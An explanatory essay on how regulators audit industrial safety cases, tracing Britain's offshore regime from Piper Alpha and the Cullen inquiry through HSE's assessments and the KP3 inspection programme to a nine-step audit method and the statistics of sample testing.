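# What a Regulator Needs to Audit a Safety Case

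## What a safety case is and what it means to audit one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator (the company or body that runs the system) writes it and submits it to a regulator, who accepts or rejects it. Britain's nuclear plants have worked this way longest. Its offshore oil and gas platforms began doing so after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the public inquiry's central recommendation was a safety case for every installation. Chemical plants and railways have safety cases too, and some AI developers have begun to write their own.

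The older way to regulate a dangerous industry is to prescribe specific precautions. Peter Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) quotes a British rule of 1965 under which nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Under a safety case regime, the operator works out what could go wrong and which precautions to take. Once the regulator accepts the case, those precautions bind the operator as a rule would. Wilkinson, a former safety case regulator, says the regime gives operators this work because nobody knows an installation as well as the people who run it. This also makes the regulator's job hard, since it has to judge an argument written by people who know the plant better than it does.

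*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors, calls for a trail in the safety case from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. The evidence is a set of facts offered in support of the claim, and the argument explains why those facts are enough.

### One gas leak, drawn as a bowtie

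Suppose an offshore platform has a module, which is a partly enclosed deck area, full of compressors that push gas into an export pipeline. The gas is flammable and under high pressure. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for offshore inspectors, lists the usual ways the gas escapes: a pipe corrodes or fractures, somebody remakes a joint badly after maintenance, the crew runs the plant without enough control over its operating conditions, or a crane drops a load on the plant.

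A bowtie diagram shows a hazardous event, such as a gas leak, in the middle. Lines connect the leak to its causes on the left and to its possible consequences on the right, such as a fire, an explosion or deaths in the living quarters. Engineers call it a bowtie because the lines narrow to the leak and fan out again. Across each line are the controls, the specific technical or organisational measures on which the operator relies. Controls on the left prevent the leak, and controls on the right limit the harm once gas is in the air.

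A control on a drawing is only a name until somebody states what it has to achieve. That statement is its performance standard, which Wilkinson defines as the performance required of a system, an item of equipment, a person or a procedure, in words or in numbers. Without it, he writes, neither operator nor regulator can measure anything. For the compressor module, part of the list might look like this:

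| Place in the bowtie | Control | Performance standard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left: badly remade joint | Leak test before restart | Every joint opened for maintenance holds test pressure for 30 minutes | Signed test records; a test carried out in front of the inspector |
| Left: corroded pipe | Survey of wall thickness | No pipe wall thinner than its design minimum | Survey readings |
| Left: pressure too high | Automatic trip | Compressor stops before pressure reaches the design limit | Trip test |
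| Right: gas cloud builds up | Gas detectors | Any flammable cloud 5 metres across sets off an alarm | Coverage study; detector tests; positions on the deck |
| Right: pipeline keeps feeding the leak | Emergency shutdown valves | Fully closed within 30 seconds of the alarm | Timed closures |
| Right: explosion beside the living quarters | Blast wall | Withstands the predicted blast pressure | Structural calculation; condition of the wall |

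The times in the example are invented, but the 5-metre cloud is a real convention. Risktec's *Making the Most of Fire and Gas Detector Mapping*, a consultancy's guide, explains that offshore designers often treat it as the largest tolerable cloud because research suggests that explosion pressures become damaging at about that size. The claim for the detectors is then that any 5-metre cloud that forms in the module will set off an alarm. The argument is a coverage study, which places an imaginary cloud at each point in the module and counts the detectors it would touch. The evidence includes the study, the test results and the detectors' actual positions.

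Working through the chain can expose a gap before any regulator sees it. Wilkinson describes a 1970s platform whose operator noticed, while preparing its safety case, that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves. The resulting modifications cost about £6 million.

### Three kinds of check on a visit

An inspector visiting this platform can test the hardware. When she holds a canister of test gas to a detector, the alarm sounds in the control room, and when she asks for a shutdown valve to be closed, it closes. She can also check the paperwork. The calibration certificates are in date, the coverage study has the right signatures and the maintenance log has no gaps.

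Alternatively, the regulator can audit against the safety case. Andrew Hopkins, an emeritus professor at the Australian National University who has written at length on the causes of industrial disasters, draws this distinction in *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012). He says a safety case changes the purpose of a site visit: the regulator goes to find out whether the controls named in the case are working as intended, and a good auditor starts from the bowtie diagrams. Wilkinson adds a prior question, whether the controls can do the job at all.

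Suppose that a year ago the operator removed the wall panels on the seaward side of the module to improve ventilation, but left the detectors where they were. HSE's *Acoustic leak detection* notes that fixed gas detection depends on the gas reaching the detector and has limitations in open, well-ventilated areas. HSE's notes on fire and gas detection describe large-scale tests that treated wall layout and wind as two of the main factors in how gas builds up in a module. With the panels gone, a breeze can carry gas away from the detectors and let a cloud gather behind the compressors, where there are no detectors. All the detectors still respond to test gas and all the certificates are in date, but the control has failed because the network no longer meets its performance standard. The inspector finds this out only if she checks the coverage study against the module on site.

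HSE's research report *Fixed flammable gas detector systems on offshore installations* makes the same distinction between whether individual detectors work and whether the network is effective. In *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates*, Hilditch and McNay reviewed British offshore records for 1992 to 2015 and found that fixed detection systems had apparently missed 48.5% of accidental gas releases. One of the two works for a detector firm, and a miss is not always a failure, since a small leak may disperse before it forms the kind of cloud the detectors are meant to catch. Even so, a miss rate near half makes it hard to assume that a detector that passes its test is an effective control.

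Paperwork can also be outright wrong. According to HSE's guide on loss of containment, the findings that should worry an inspector include safety actions recorded as complete when nobody has changed the plant.

### Acceptance at a desk, audit on site

Acceptance is the regulator's formal decision that a safety case is good enough for the operation to start or continue. Much of the review that leads to it happens at a desk. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a British production platform must normally submit its case at least six months before starting up, and may not operate until the regulator has accepted it.

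HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance on the rules that preceded the present ones, told inspectors that acceptance of a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe". Under that guidance, to demonstrate something meant to show it rather than prove it, and assessors judged the information in the safety case without verifying it. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower (MOM) takes a similar approach to major hazard sites. Under its *Safety case assessment guide*, assessors take information at face value unless they have clear evidence to the contrary.

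A desk review can still find many problems. In its 2005 guidance, HSE told inspectors to treat a case as deficient if its hazard identification was too weak to support the decisions based on it, or if further risk reduction was reasonably practicable. For the compressor module, a competent desk reviewer might notice that the coverage study assumed still air, or that no control protected the pipework from a dropped crane load, but would not notice the missing wall.

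Practice varies more than the guidance suggests. Wilkinson reports that inspectors did a great deal of on-site checking before acceptance for new installations or after large changes, but otherwise left much of it to later inspections and audits. He says this checking had to happen at some point because an installation often did not match its safety case, and could be run better or worse than the case suggested.

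The law connects the two stages. Under the 2015 regulations, the operator must follow the procedures and arrangements in the accepted case. If it makes a material change to the installation, it must revise the case and have it accepted again. If taking down the wall was such a change, the operator broke the law by not revising the case, but someone has to inspect the installation to find that out.

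### Hopkins's five elements

Hopkins wrote for American regulators who were considering the British and Australian model. He set out five features, all of which a regime needs in order to work.

1. A hazard-management framework. The operator must identify every major hazard, choose controls and plan how to keep them working.
2. A requirement to make the case to the regulator. The operator has to explain how it assessed the risks and why it chose one control over another, and the regulator has to accept or reject the result.
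3. A competent and independent regulator, which in his fuller account must also be well resourced.
4. Workforce involvement. Employees take part in developing the case, and auditors consult their elected representatives on site. They often know which procedures people really follow.
5. A general duty of care on the operator.

The general duty requires the operator to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Hopkins explains that, on the leading legal interpretation, the operator must adopt an effective precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution that costs somewhat more than its expected benefit is therefore still compulsory. ONR expects a nuclear operator to document every option it considered, and to reject an option only if it is less effective than the chosen one or grossly disproportionate.

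Nobody has managed to define "grossly" precisely. One method multiplies the number of lives a precaution would save by a money value per life and compares the result with the precaution's cost. Hopkins rejects this, partly because such values vary with national income, so a pipeline company could justify spending far less on safety in Nigeria than in Japan. He reports that the British regulator championed the method at first but later backed away from it, towards good industry practice as the test. Wilkinson gives an example of what risk calculations can miss. On one gas platform, the main export pipeline ran beside the living quarters, and the operator's risk calculation showed no need for changes. Good engineering practice suggested otherwise, and the operator ended up strengthening the blast walls and pipe supports and fitting a system to vent the gas automatically. HSE inspectors follow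 the instruction *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* (2025) when they make such judgements case by case.

Although the duty is vague, it lets a regulator refuse a standard that falls short of good practice without finding a specific rule that the operator has broken. Hopkins contrasts this with the aftermath of the Texas City refinery disaster, when the American workplace safety agency proposed $87 million in further fines against BP in 2009. One dispute concerned old relief valves. BP replied that the relevant industry standard was only a "recommended practice", and that most other refineries did not meet it either. Under an ALARP duty, the court would ask whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable, and its argument about the standard's status would not help.

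### Why legislation is not enough

Hopkins writes that many governments have made a serious error in thinking that a safety case regime needs only the right statute. If no competent outsider challenges a safety case, it can be wrong throughout without anyone noticing, as he believes happened with the case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006.

Wilkinson thinks that most of the value of a safety case lies in preparing it, which can lead to results like the £6 million of pipework changes. But he argues that operators prepare a case rigorously because they know that a competent regulator will challenge it, so the benefit depends on who reads it.

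Statistics cannot settle whether these regimes prevent major accidents. A 2006 study for HSE, cited by Hopkins, found no direct evidence that Britain's onshore regime had reduced the risk of major accidents, but the researchers had expected none because such accidents are so rare. Wilkinson cites a 1995 Aberdeen University study that credited the offshore regime with more attention to risk and better safety management. That is encouraging, but it does not show how many explosions the regime prevented. The case for a strong regulator rests mostly on the judgement of people who have worked in these regimes and on the findings of accident inquiries.

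A "strong regulator" needs independence, enforcement powers, resources and competence, and a body can have some of these without the others. The sources tend to combine them. *What makes an effective relationship between a regulator and dutyholder?* (Berry, Vassie and McBride, 2024) reproduces a list from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency that lists independence and enforcement powers separately but combines resources and competence, which are also better separated.

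Competence is the knowledge and skill to challenge the operator's specialists. Reviewing the compressor module, for instance, requires someone who understands how gas moves in wind. Hopkins thinks that regulators must be able to talk to company risk managers as equals, and that governments will have to pay these regulators far more than inspectors traditionally earn. A competent reviewer has people who could have found the flaw without the operator pointing it out.

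Resources are the staff, time and money to use that knowledge. An auditor needs enough qualified people with enough hours to examine the safety case. An agency may have an excellent specialist in gas dispersion but only one to cover forty platforms. The royal commission on the Pike River coal mine explosion in New Zealand, which Berry and colleagues quote, found the regulator short of "focus, resourcing and inspection capacity".

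A reviewer is independent when their pay, appointment, judgement and freedom to publish are not subject to the operator's control or to political or commercial pressure. The 2015 regulations set a narrower requirement for the private verifiers whom offshore operators must hire to examine safety-critical equipment. Verifiers may not examine anything they are or have been responsible for. This stops engineers from checking their own work, but the operator still hires the verifier. Judging a reviewer's independence therefore also means asking who could punish them for an unwelcome answer.

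A regulator's mandate is its legal powers and duties to see evidence, enter sites, run tests, refuse a case, order changes and stop an operation. Under the same regulations, the British authority can order an operator to revise an accepted case, suspend the case if the revision is not good enough, and prohibit operation if the proposed measures against a major accident are insufficient. Wilkinson expects regulators to use such powers rarely, since an operator who takes them seriously can usually be persuaded to act. A reviewer's mandate therefore depends on what it could insist on seeing and what it could stop, even if it rarely uses those powers.

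## Piper Alpha and the replacement of Britain's offshore regulator

In the 1980s the Department of Energy regulated safety on Britain's offshore platforms. It inspected them regularly and sometimes took operators to court. One of these platforms was Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform run by the American company Occidental. Energy Voice quotes Cabinet minutes in which the energy secretary told colleagues that his inspectors had finished their annual routine inspection of Piper Alpha on 28 June 1988, eight days before it exploded.

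On the evening of 6 July, a pump failed and the night shift started the standby pump. *Process Safety*, an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, recounts that the night shift knew about two maintenance jobs, but nobody had passed on vital information about a third. At 10 p.m. an explosion tore through the gas compression module. Three high-pressure pipelines held enough oil and gas for the explosion to lead to the loss of the platform. About 62 of the men on board escaped, mainly by climbing down knotted ropes or jumping. The disaster killed 167 people, most of them in the living quarters.

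Platforms guard against this kind of mistake with a permit-to-work system. A supervisor issues a written permit before anyone opens up equipment, and control room operators should be able to tell from the open permits which equipment they must not start. In The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, a Glasgow University professor called the failure of this system a major factor in the disaster. The public inquiry found gross deficiencies in the system, even though there had already been a death on Piper and a prosecution.

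### What the inspections missed

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry and reported in November 1990. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) printed part of his assessment of the department's inspections of June 1987 and June 1988. He accepted that an inspector can only sample, but still judged the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". They had missed deficiencies that he called clear-cut and easy to find.

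According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, energy secretary John Wakeham told MPs that the department's inspections of Piper had found a number of deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions of Occidental. The department did not prosecute after an earlier explosion on Piper, in March 1984, because it saw little benefit in doing so. Ministers explained in Hansard's *Piper Alpha* that the cause was probably a design fault, that Occidental had corrected it promptly and that a conviction was uncertain. The department had legal powers and used them, so a weak mandate does not explain the missed deficiencies.

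At the end of a visit, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1988), the inspector wrote in the operator's logbook what the owner or the platform's manager had to do or stop doing, and left a list of further points if necessary. According to another answer that month, also in Hansard (1988), the certifying authority, rather than the inspector, was responsible for the structural fire safety of the modules. For Piper, that authority was Lloyd's Register of Shipping.

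A logbook entry works well for a corroded ladder or a missing guard, but poorly for a permit-to-work system, which can fail on any shift while the forms look complete. To test the system, an inspector would have to compare open permits with the work under way, watch a shift handover, and ask managers how they knew that people followed the procedure.

The inspectorate was also understaffed. After the report came out, the MP Gavin Strang claimed that half of the inspectors' posts had been vacant at the time of the disaster, and more than a third at the start of 1990. Hansard's *North Sea Safety* records that Colin Moynihan, an energy minister, replied by pointing to a 23% pay rise meant to attract recruits. Cullen accepted that "persistent undermanning and inadequate guidance" had made the inspections less effective. But he also questioned "in a fundamental sense" whether inspection of this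 type could ever show how well an operator managed safety. If he was right, a fully staffed inspectorate could have visited Piper twice as often and still not learned how Occidental controlled maintenance work.

### What Cullen proposed instead

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. The first was that every installation should have a safety case. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes his wording at length. The case had to address hazards and controls, and also show that the operator's safety management system was adequate. Cullen said this system should set out the company's safety objectives, the arrangements for meeting them, the performance standards and the means of checking that people met those standards. A permit-to-work system is clearly part of this.

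He then arranged the checking in layers, in which the operator regularly audits its own management system and the regulator reviews a selection of those audits. The regulator also carries out further audits as it sees fit and inspects regularly to check that the system produces satisfactory results. Inspectors therefore still go offshore, but they now treat a defect they find there as evidence about the management system that failed to prevent it.

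Some companies objected to the requirement that the regulator formally accept each safety case. Onshore chemical sites had submitted safety reports since 1984 without needing acceptance, and these companies saw no reason for offshore rules to go further. Barrell (1992), then chief executive of HSE's new Offshore Safety Division, answered them in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. He wrote that an onshore report only had to supply information, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and it would make no sense to require a demonstration without deciding whether it succeeded. The argument seems right, and it means that the regulator needs staff who can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

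### Taking safety away from the energy department

Cullen also recommended a single regulator inside HSE. The argument for taking the job away from the Department of Energy was that the same ministry promoted oil production and policed safety, a conflict that the Glasgow professor stressed in The Independent. Macleod and Richardson (2018) say in *Piper Alpha* that the loss of this one platform affected 10% of British oil production, so an inspector who wanted to shut such a platform would have been asking his own department to give up much of what it existed to promote. In the passages on the inspections, however, Cullen blamed staffing, guidance and method, and a regulator with no interest in oil could have had all of those faults. Independence removed a reason to go easy on operators, but inspectors also needed to know how to audit a permit-to-work system.

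The case for leaving safety with the department rested mostly on expertise. J. H. Burgoyne's review of offshore safety had recommended in 1980 that the department keep the job, and its inspectors knew the industry. Cullen recommended HSE "on balance", as Wakeham described it in Hansard (1991). Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA Proposes Single Regulatory Entity* (1990) reports that the operators' trade association, the UK Offshore Operators Association, asked the inquiry for a single regulator in place of the four bodies then responsible, and for audits of operators' management to supplement inspection. Once the government had chosen HSE, the operators hoped for a quick transfer but worried about HSE's resources and its ability to recruit people with offshore experience, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* (1990).

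That was a fair worry, but HSE had been assessing onshore safety reports for years, and the job now needed that experience. The offshore industry, as Wilkinson notes, had been insulated from the development of safety cases. The government had to choose between people who knew platforms and others who could assess such documents, and either group would have to learn the skills it lacked.

### From 100 staff to 400

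The Offshore Safety Division opened in April 1991, when responsibility passed from the energy secretary to the employment secretary, but the plan allowed three years to build its workforce. Barrell reports that it began with about 100 staff. A year later it had 226, including 108 inspectors, and it aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government promised to raise the budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

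The division also had to work out how to judge a safety case. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes long discussions with the associations of platform operators and rig owners, which ended in a signed memorandum on the basis of assessment and how a company could appeal against a refusal. The division then wrote formal procedures, planned the order of assessments and kept auditable records. For each installation, a case manager recommended acceptance or refusal, and senior managers made the decision and notified the company and the workforce's representatives.

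Assessors raised formal concerns in "issue notes". A level 1 note meant the company had to resolve the matter before HSE could accept the case, and a level 2 note meant the matter might prevent acceptance. Lower levels covered requests for information and progress reports. HSE promised to give the company a chance to respond before rejecting a case. Companies that had never written a safety case needed to know what an assessor would look for, although agreeing the procedure with the industry beforehand could look too cosy.

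### The first 216 cases

The 1992 regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Operators of existing installations had until 30 November 1993 to submit their cases, and HSE received all 216 on time. HSE then had two years to assess them. From 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation without an accepted case.

HSE had planned to complete 118 assessments by 31 March 1995, sixteen months into those two years, but it had completed 92 and accepted 89. That left 124 to complete in eight months, at nearly three times the average rate since the submission deadline, though many were no doubt under way. The deadline put pressure on HSE as well as on the companies, because if HSE ran late, it would have to rush its assessments or installations would have to stop work while they waited.

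HSE had not refused a single case by then. It had issued 13 level 1 notes and 575 level 2 notes, and companies had resolved 545 of the 588. Some of the results were substantial:

| Installation | Problem HSE raised | What the company did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Floating production platform | Possible catastrophic failure of the moorings | Replaced six mooring lines |
| Drilling rig | Whether crew could reach the aft lifeboats in a fire | Promised extra heat protection along the routes |
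| Drilling rig | "Fundamental flaws" in the risk calculations | Redid much of the analysis and resubmitted sections |
| Drilling rig | No demonstration that risks were tolerable, and no commitment to upgrade | Withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig in Britain |

The last of these was a refusal in all but name. The major changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

Most notes had less effect. HSE analysed the responses for a limited number of cases and found that about 10% of notes led to tangible improvements in safety. Another 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% led it to supply more information. Like Wilkinson, HSE argued that the prospect of a challenge had already led companies to make improvements, but admitted it could not easily measure this effect.

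The subjects of the notes are more worrying, because only 15% concerned management systems, which Cullen thought the old inspections could not assess. About 45% concerned engineering and 40% hazard analysis and risk assessment. Management may have been the best part of the cases, or engineers reading documents may have found more to say about engineering. Either way, a written description of a permit-to-work system reveals little about how the night shift uses it, so HSE had to leave much of the testing to its later offshore inspections.

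Assessors also found industry-wide weaknesses that they could not settle one case at a time. One was a lack of meaningful performance standards, especially for fire and gas detection. HSE left this to further regulations and guidance, and meanwhile accepted safety cases even though the industry often had not properly specified what its gas detectors must achieve. HSE had also received thirteen safety cases for new platform designs, some of them too late for its comments to have much effect on the project. Companies that wrote in detail tended to submit late, because the detail only emerged as the design progressed.

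### Did the new regime make platforms safer?

HSE's evaluation drew on thirteen safety cases with usable figures for risk before and after planned improvements. By the operators' own estimates, the total number of expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction, and HSE warned that commercial changes and other work after Piper Alpha had contributed to it.

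HSE hired Aberdeen University researchers to survey companies separately, partly so that managers would speak frankly. Nine of the 21 companies said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. The researchers estimated the industry's spending on the regulations at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Many managers complained of bureaucracy, but they generally supported the idea of a safety case. The survey is good evidence that companies changed how they managed safety, but it could not separate the influence of HSE's assessors from that of the memory of 167 deaths.

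Doubts about offshore maintenance continued under the new regulator. In *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, Woolfson reported that a government inspection of Piper Bravo, a later platform, had found serious maintenance shortfalls. According to some of his sources, eleven important safety valves did not work properly during a shutdown.

### The arrangement after 2013

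In 2013 HSE merged its offshore division into a new Energy Division, although Cullen had wanted a division devoted to offshore safety alone. Oilfield Technology's *Concerns raised over offshore HSE inspections in run up to Piper Alpha* reported that 75% of oil and gas workers surveyed believed the merger would undermine safety. The survey shows that workers had lost confidence, which matters in a regime that relies on them to speak up, but it does not show that inspections got worse.

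The same year, the European Union adopted a directive on offshore safety in response to the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico. Britain put it into effect through the 2015 regulations. Thompson and Taylor, who work for a consultancy in Aberdeen, describe the main changes. Operators now had to cover major environmental damage that might follow an accident and write a corporate policy on preventing major accidents. The regulator became a joint authority of HSE and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which gave an energy ministry a share in the regulator again, 24 years after the government had moved safety out of one.

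Thompson and Taylor think that the regime has drifted from Cullen's purpose. The number of regulations grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015, and they saw no sign that anyone had fundamentally reviewed whether the existing ones prevented major accidents. Some safety cases now run to 800 or 1,000 pages. In their view, operators once used the case to challenge their own designs and now use it to satisfy the regulator. They report this as a growing perception in the industry but do not measure it, and consultants who write safety cases see the paperwork at its worst. They also say that after acceptance the regulator can comment only on material changes and on breaches of the case. This understates the regulator's powers, since under the 2015 regulations it can order a revision and suspend an accepted case.

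Thompson and Taylor's explanation for the length of safety cases is still convincing. The regulator publishes nineteen templates and guides for its assessors, from corrosion to diving. Each specialist wants enough detail to judge one part of the installation, so the safety case has to contain all of it. HSE had overcome the shortage of expertise that worried operators in 1990, and the cases grew longer accordingly. Thompson and Taylor would give the workforce a short version and let specialists look up the detail in the operator's databases. That would make the case easier to read, but assessors would need full access to the databases and enough time to search them.

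## How offshore inspectors test the controls in a safety case

British offshore operators had needed an accepted safety case since November 1995. In 2004 HSE's Offshore Division began Key Programme 3 (KP3), a three-year programme of inspections to check whether the equipment described in those cases still worked. Powell (2008), the head of the division, explains that low oil prices in the 1990s had led companies to cut their offshore workforce, which reduced maintenance. Much of the infrastructure had reached or passed the end of its design life, and equipment failures had directly caused two deaths in 2002.

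KP3 dealt with safety-critical elements, the offshore term for the equipment and software among a safety case's controls.

### How HSE ran the programme

Inspectors visited nearly 100 installations belonging to 33 companies, about 40% of the platforms on the British continental shelf according to Offshore Technology. They went to fixed platforms, floating production vessels and ten mobile drilling rigs. Powell gives no rule for how HSE chose them, so the results may not hold for the installations HSE did not visit.

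HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes the method. Each team had two specialists, usually from different disciplines, and a regulatory inspector. They worked through standard templates, some for the company's offices and some for the platform, and gave each topic a colour. Red meant a major failing or a breach of the law, amber an isolated failure or an incomplete system, and green compliance. White meant that the team had not tested the item or had no evidence, so an untested control did not count as sound. A central committee then read the reports and gave each platform one overall colour per topic, to guard against lenient or harsh teams. According to Powell, HSE sent the operator a letter for an amber and considered enforcement for a red.

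The teams also watched tests of individual controls, such as emergency shutdown valves and the fire dampers that protect the temporary refuge, the part of the platform where the crew shelter during an accident. Fire dampers are flaps in the refuge's ventilation ducts that close to keep out fire, smoke and gas for as long as people need to stay inside, usually about an hour.

Many safety cases claimed that the fire dampers in the ventilation systems would be available about 99% of the time, and the operators' estimates of the risk to the crew depended on that figure. HSE's *Testing regime for offshore TR-HVAC fire dampers & TR pressurisation requirements* (2006) reports that of 17 ventilation systems tested in 2005 and 2006, eight had serious defects and five had minor ones. Most of the failings were dampers that did not operate as designed. If each system had been 99% reliable, there would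 have been an 84% chance of no failures among the 17. A system can contain several dampers, which makes a failure somewhere in it more likely, but that cannot plausibly explain serious defects in eight systems. HSE's *Testing of HVAC dampers* (2005) lists electrical and pneumatic faults and stuck or badly adjusted linkages among the causes.

Operators could miss such faults because of how they tested. One common method is to send a signal from the control room to the damper and check that it closes. HSE called this a useful check but not a full test, because it bypasses the detector. In a full-loop test, a technician applies gas or smoke to a detector, and the whole chain has to work. Inspectors had seen several cases in which detectors in the air intake took minutes to detect gas. An international standard allows dampers 2 to 4 seconds to close after the signal, and KP3 found no slow-moving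 dampers. But a damper could meet the standard and still let gas into the refuge if the detector responded slowly. HSE suspected that fast-moving air in the duct diluted the gas or kept it away from the detectors, and commissioned laboratory work to find out.

Among the rest of the equipment, Powell reports that the main structures and the main pipes and vessels containing oil and gas were in reasonable condition, while valves and other ancillary equipment continued to decline. According to Offshore Technology, 58% of installations scored red or amber for the physical state of the plant. It also gives a figure of 16% for red, but it is unclear whether this is 16% of all installations or of the 58%.

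Chris Allen of Oil & Gas UK, the industry's trade association, told Offshore Technology that the installations were not unsafe, because HSE would otherwise have had a duty to shut them down. A platform with stuck dampers can run for years without harm because the dampers matter only in a fire or a gas leak, but HSE had accepted safety cases that relied on them in those events.

### Why nobody had noticed

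The performance standards were part of the problem, a weakness HSE had already noted in 1995. Some companies applied one generic standard to all their platforms although the equipment differed, and many had no criteria for deciding whether a control had passed its test. Powell writes that, as a result, onshore managers could not tell whether their safety-critical equipment met its standards. Work orders were often only weakly linked to the standard, so a technician might know that a valve was due for a test but not how fast it had to close.

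Maintenance had also fallen behind. Safety and Health Practitioner's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) mentions backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine work, about thirteen years' work for one person. Izundu's *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* (2007) reported that HSE called some backlogs "unacceptable".

HSE held senior managers responsible for giving maintenance too low a priority. Many of them monitored injuries to individual workers more closely than the warning signs of a major accident. The industry was doing well on injuries, with major injuries falling from 75 in 1998/99 to 45 in 2007/08. Powell also points out that managers were under constant pressure from financial benchmarks to cut costs, with no comparable pressure to reduce risks. He wanted engineers to have a strong reporting line to the board.

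Old age does not explain everything, because maintenance systems varied widely between platforms of the same company. Mobile drilling rigs did better than fixed platforms overall. Powell suggests several reasons, including simpler equipment, resale value, and extensive audits by the companies hiring a rig, both before and during the hire.

Powell's article traces the causes of the decline to the companies and does not discuss why a decade of HSE inspections had failed to stop a deterioration that began in the 1990s. Part of the reason is probably that inspectors cannot easily see a trend when they write up each visit differently. In KP3 they used one method everywhere, and a central team compared the results across the industry.

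The programme led HSE to issue 18 improvement or prohibition notices between March 2005 and October 2007. These notices order a company to fix a fault or stop an activity. HSE released results for individual operators in March 2008 after a freedom of information request, according to its *Offshore Industry* (2008). The industry began to share figures on maintenance backlogs, and HSE's follow-up review in 2009 found good progress. But critical valves continued to fail. Willis Towers Watson's *How to ensure critical element dependability?* cites an HSE laboratory study that counted about 180 failures of riser shutdown valves, which cut off the pipelines connected to a platform, in the seven years to March 2014. The count includes valves that failed a test, so testing caught some of these failures.

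### An audit in nine steps

The KP3 templates gave HSE comparable scores. To judge a single safety case in depth, an inspector can instead follow one hazard from its identification, through the controls, to the relevant parts of the management system. Cooke and Sheers (2003), in *Safety Case Implementation*, call this a "vertical slice" and describe how their agency in the Australian state of Victoria did it on site. On an imaginary North Sea platform, a vertical slice might go as follows.

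1. **Choose a major hazard.** The inspector picks a fire in the gas-processing area that sends smoke towards the refuge.
2. **List its controls.** From the bowtie she writes down the smoke and gas detectors, the fire dampers, the air pressure that keeps smoke out of the refuge, and the door seals. Under the criteria in Evans's *The Assessment of Technical Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports*, written for HSE's onshore assessors, a safety report should show a clear link between each major hazard and the measures against it. A missing link is a finding before she has left the office.
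3. **Pick some of them.** She takes the dampers and the detectors that trigger them, because the crew's lives depend on them and their hinges corrode in sea air. HSE's onshore inspectors also concentrate on the most critical controls, especially those most vulnerable to failure, according to HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, a guide for chemical sites.
4. **Read the performance standard.** "Dampers shall close on demand" is too vague to test. She needs a time limit, the event that starts the clock, and the share of demands on which the damper must work.
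5. **Watch a test.** A technician puts test gas on the detector in the intake duct while she times the closure. She watches the blade itself through an inspection hatch, in case the indicator in the control room is wrong.
6. **Trace the maintenance record.** She finds the last failed test and follows it to the repair and the retest. HSE prefers the technician who did the job to write the entry. Energy Voice reported a complaint from a contractor that the paperwork for fire-fighting water systems on some North Sea platforms did not match the equipment, and that months later HSE had still not inspected it physically. This is one side's allegation, but no check of the documents alone could settle it.
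7. **Interview the people responsible.** The technician should know what counts as a failure. The control room operator should know what to do if a damper stays open. If somebody postponed a repair, she asks the manager who approved it what the crew relied on in the meantime.
8. **Ask whether the control would work in the accident described.** Test gas held against a detector does not behave like a thin cloud drawn into a duct by a running fan. The fire might also cut the power or air supply that moves the damper. No certificate answers these questions, so this step demands the most expertise.
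9. **Act on the gap.** If a damper sticks, the operator has to repair it, and the inspector has to find out why its own tests missed the fault. Depending on the danger, she can write a letter, issue a notice or stop the activity. Onshore, HSE sends its report within four weeks where it can, and always checks that the operator has completed the required actions.

### How many valves to test

Suppose a platform has many shutdown valves, and one in ten is defective and would fail in an emergency. An inspector who tests one valve at random has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. If she tests ten, she still has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of finding no defect.

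If a fraction *p* of the valves is defective and an inspector tests *n* of them, the chance of finding no defect is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula applies to independent trials of any control that sometimes fails, including a monitor on an AI system. The table assumes that one inspector can witness four full tests a day, which is a guess.

| Valves tested | Chance of finding no defect if 1 in 10 is defective | Chance of finding no defect if 1 in 100 is defective | Inspector-days |
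|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 5 |
| 29 | 4.7% | 75% | 7.25 |
| 299 | Practically zero | Just under 5% | 75 |

An inspector needs 29 tests to bring the chance of missing a defect that affects one in ten controls below 5%. Across 100 platforms, going from ten tests to 29 would add 475 inspector-days for a single type of control, which is more than two inspectors' full-time work, excluding travel and report writing. A small population reduces the number of tests somewhat. If a platform has only 40 valves and four are defective, 21 tests are enough, because each valve that passes makes the remaining ones more likely to be defective.

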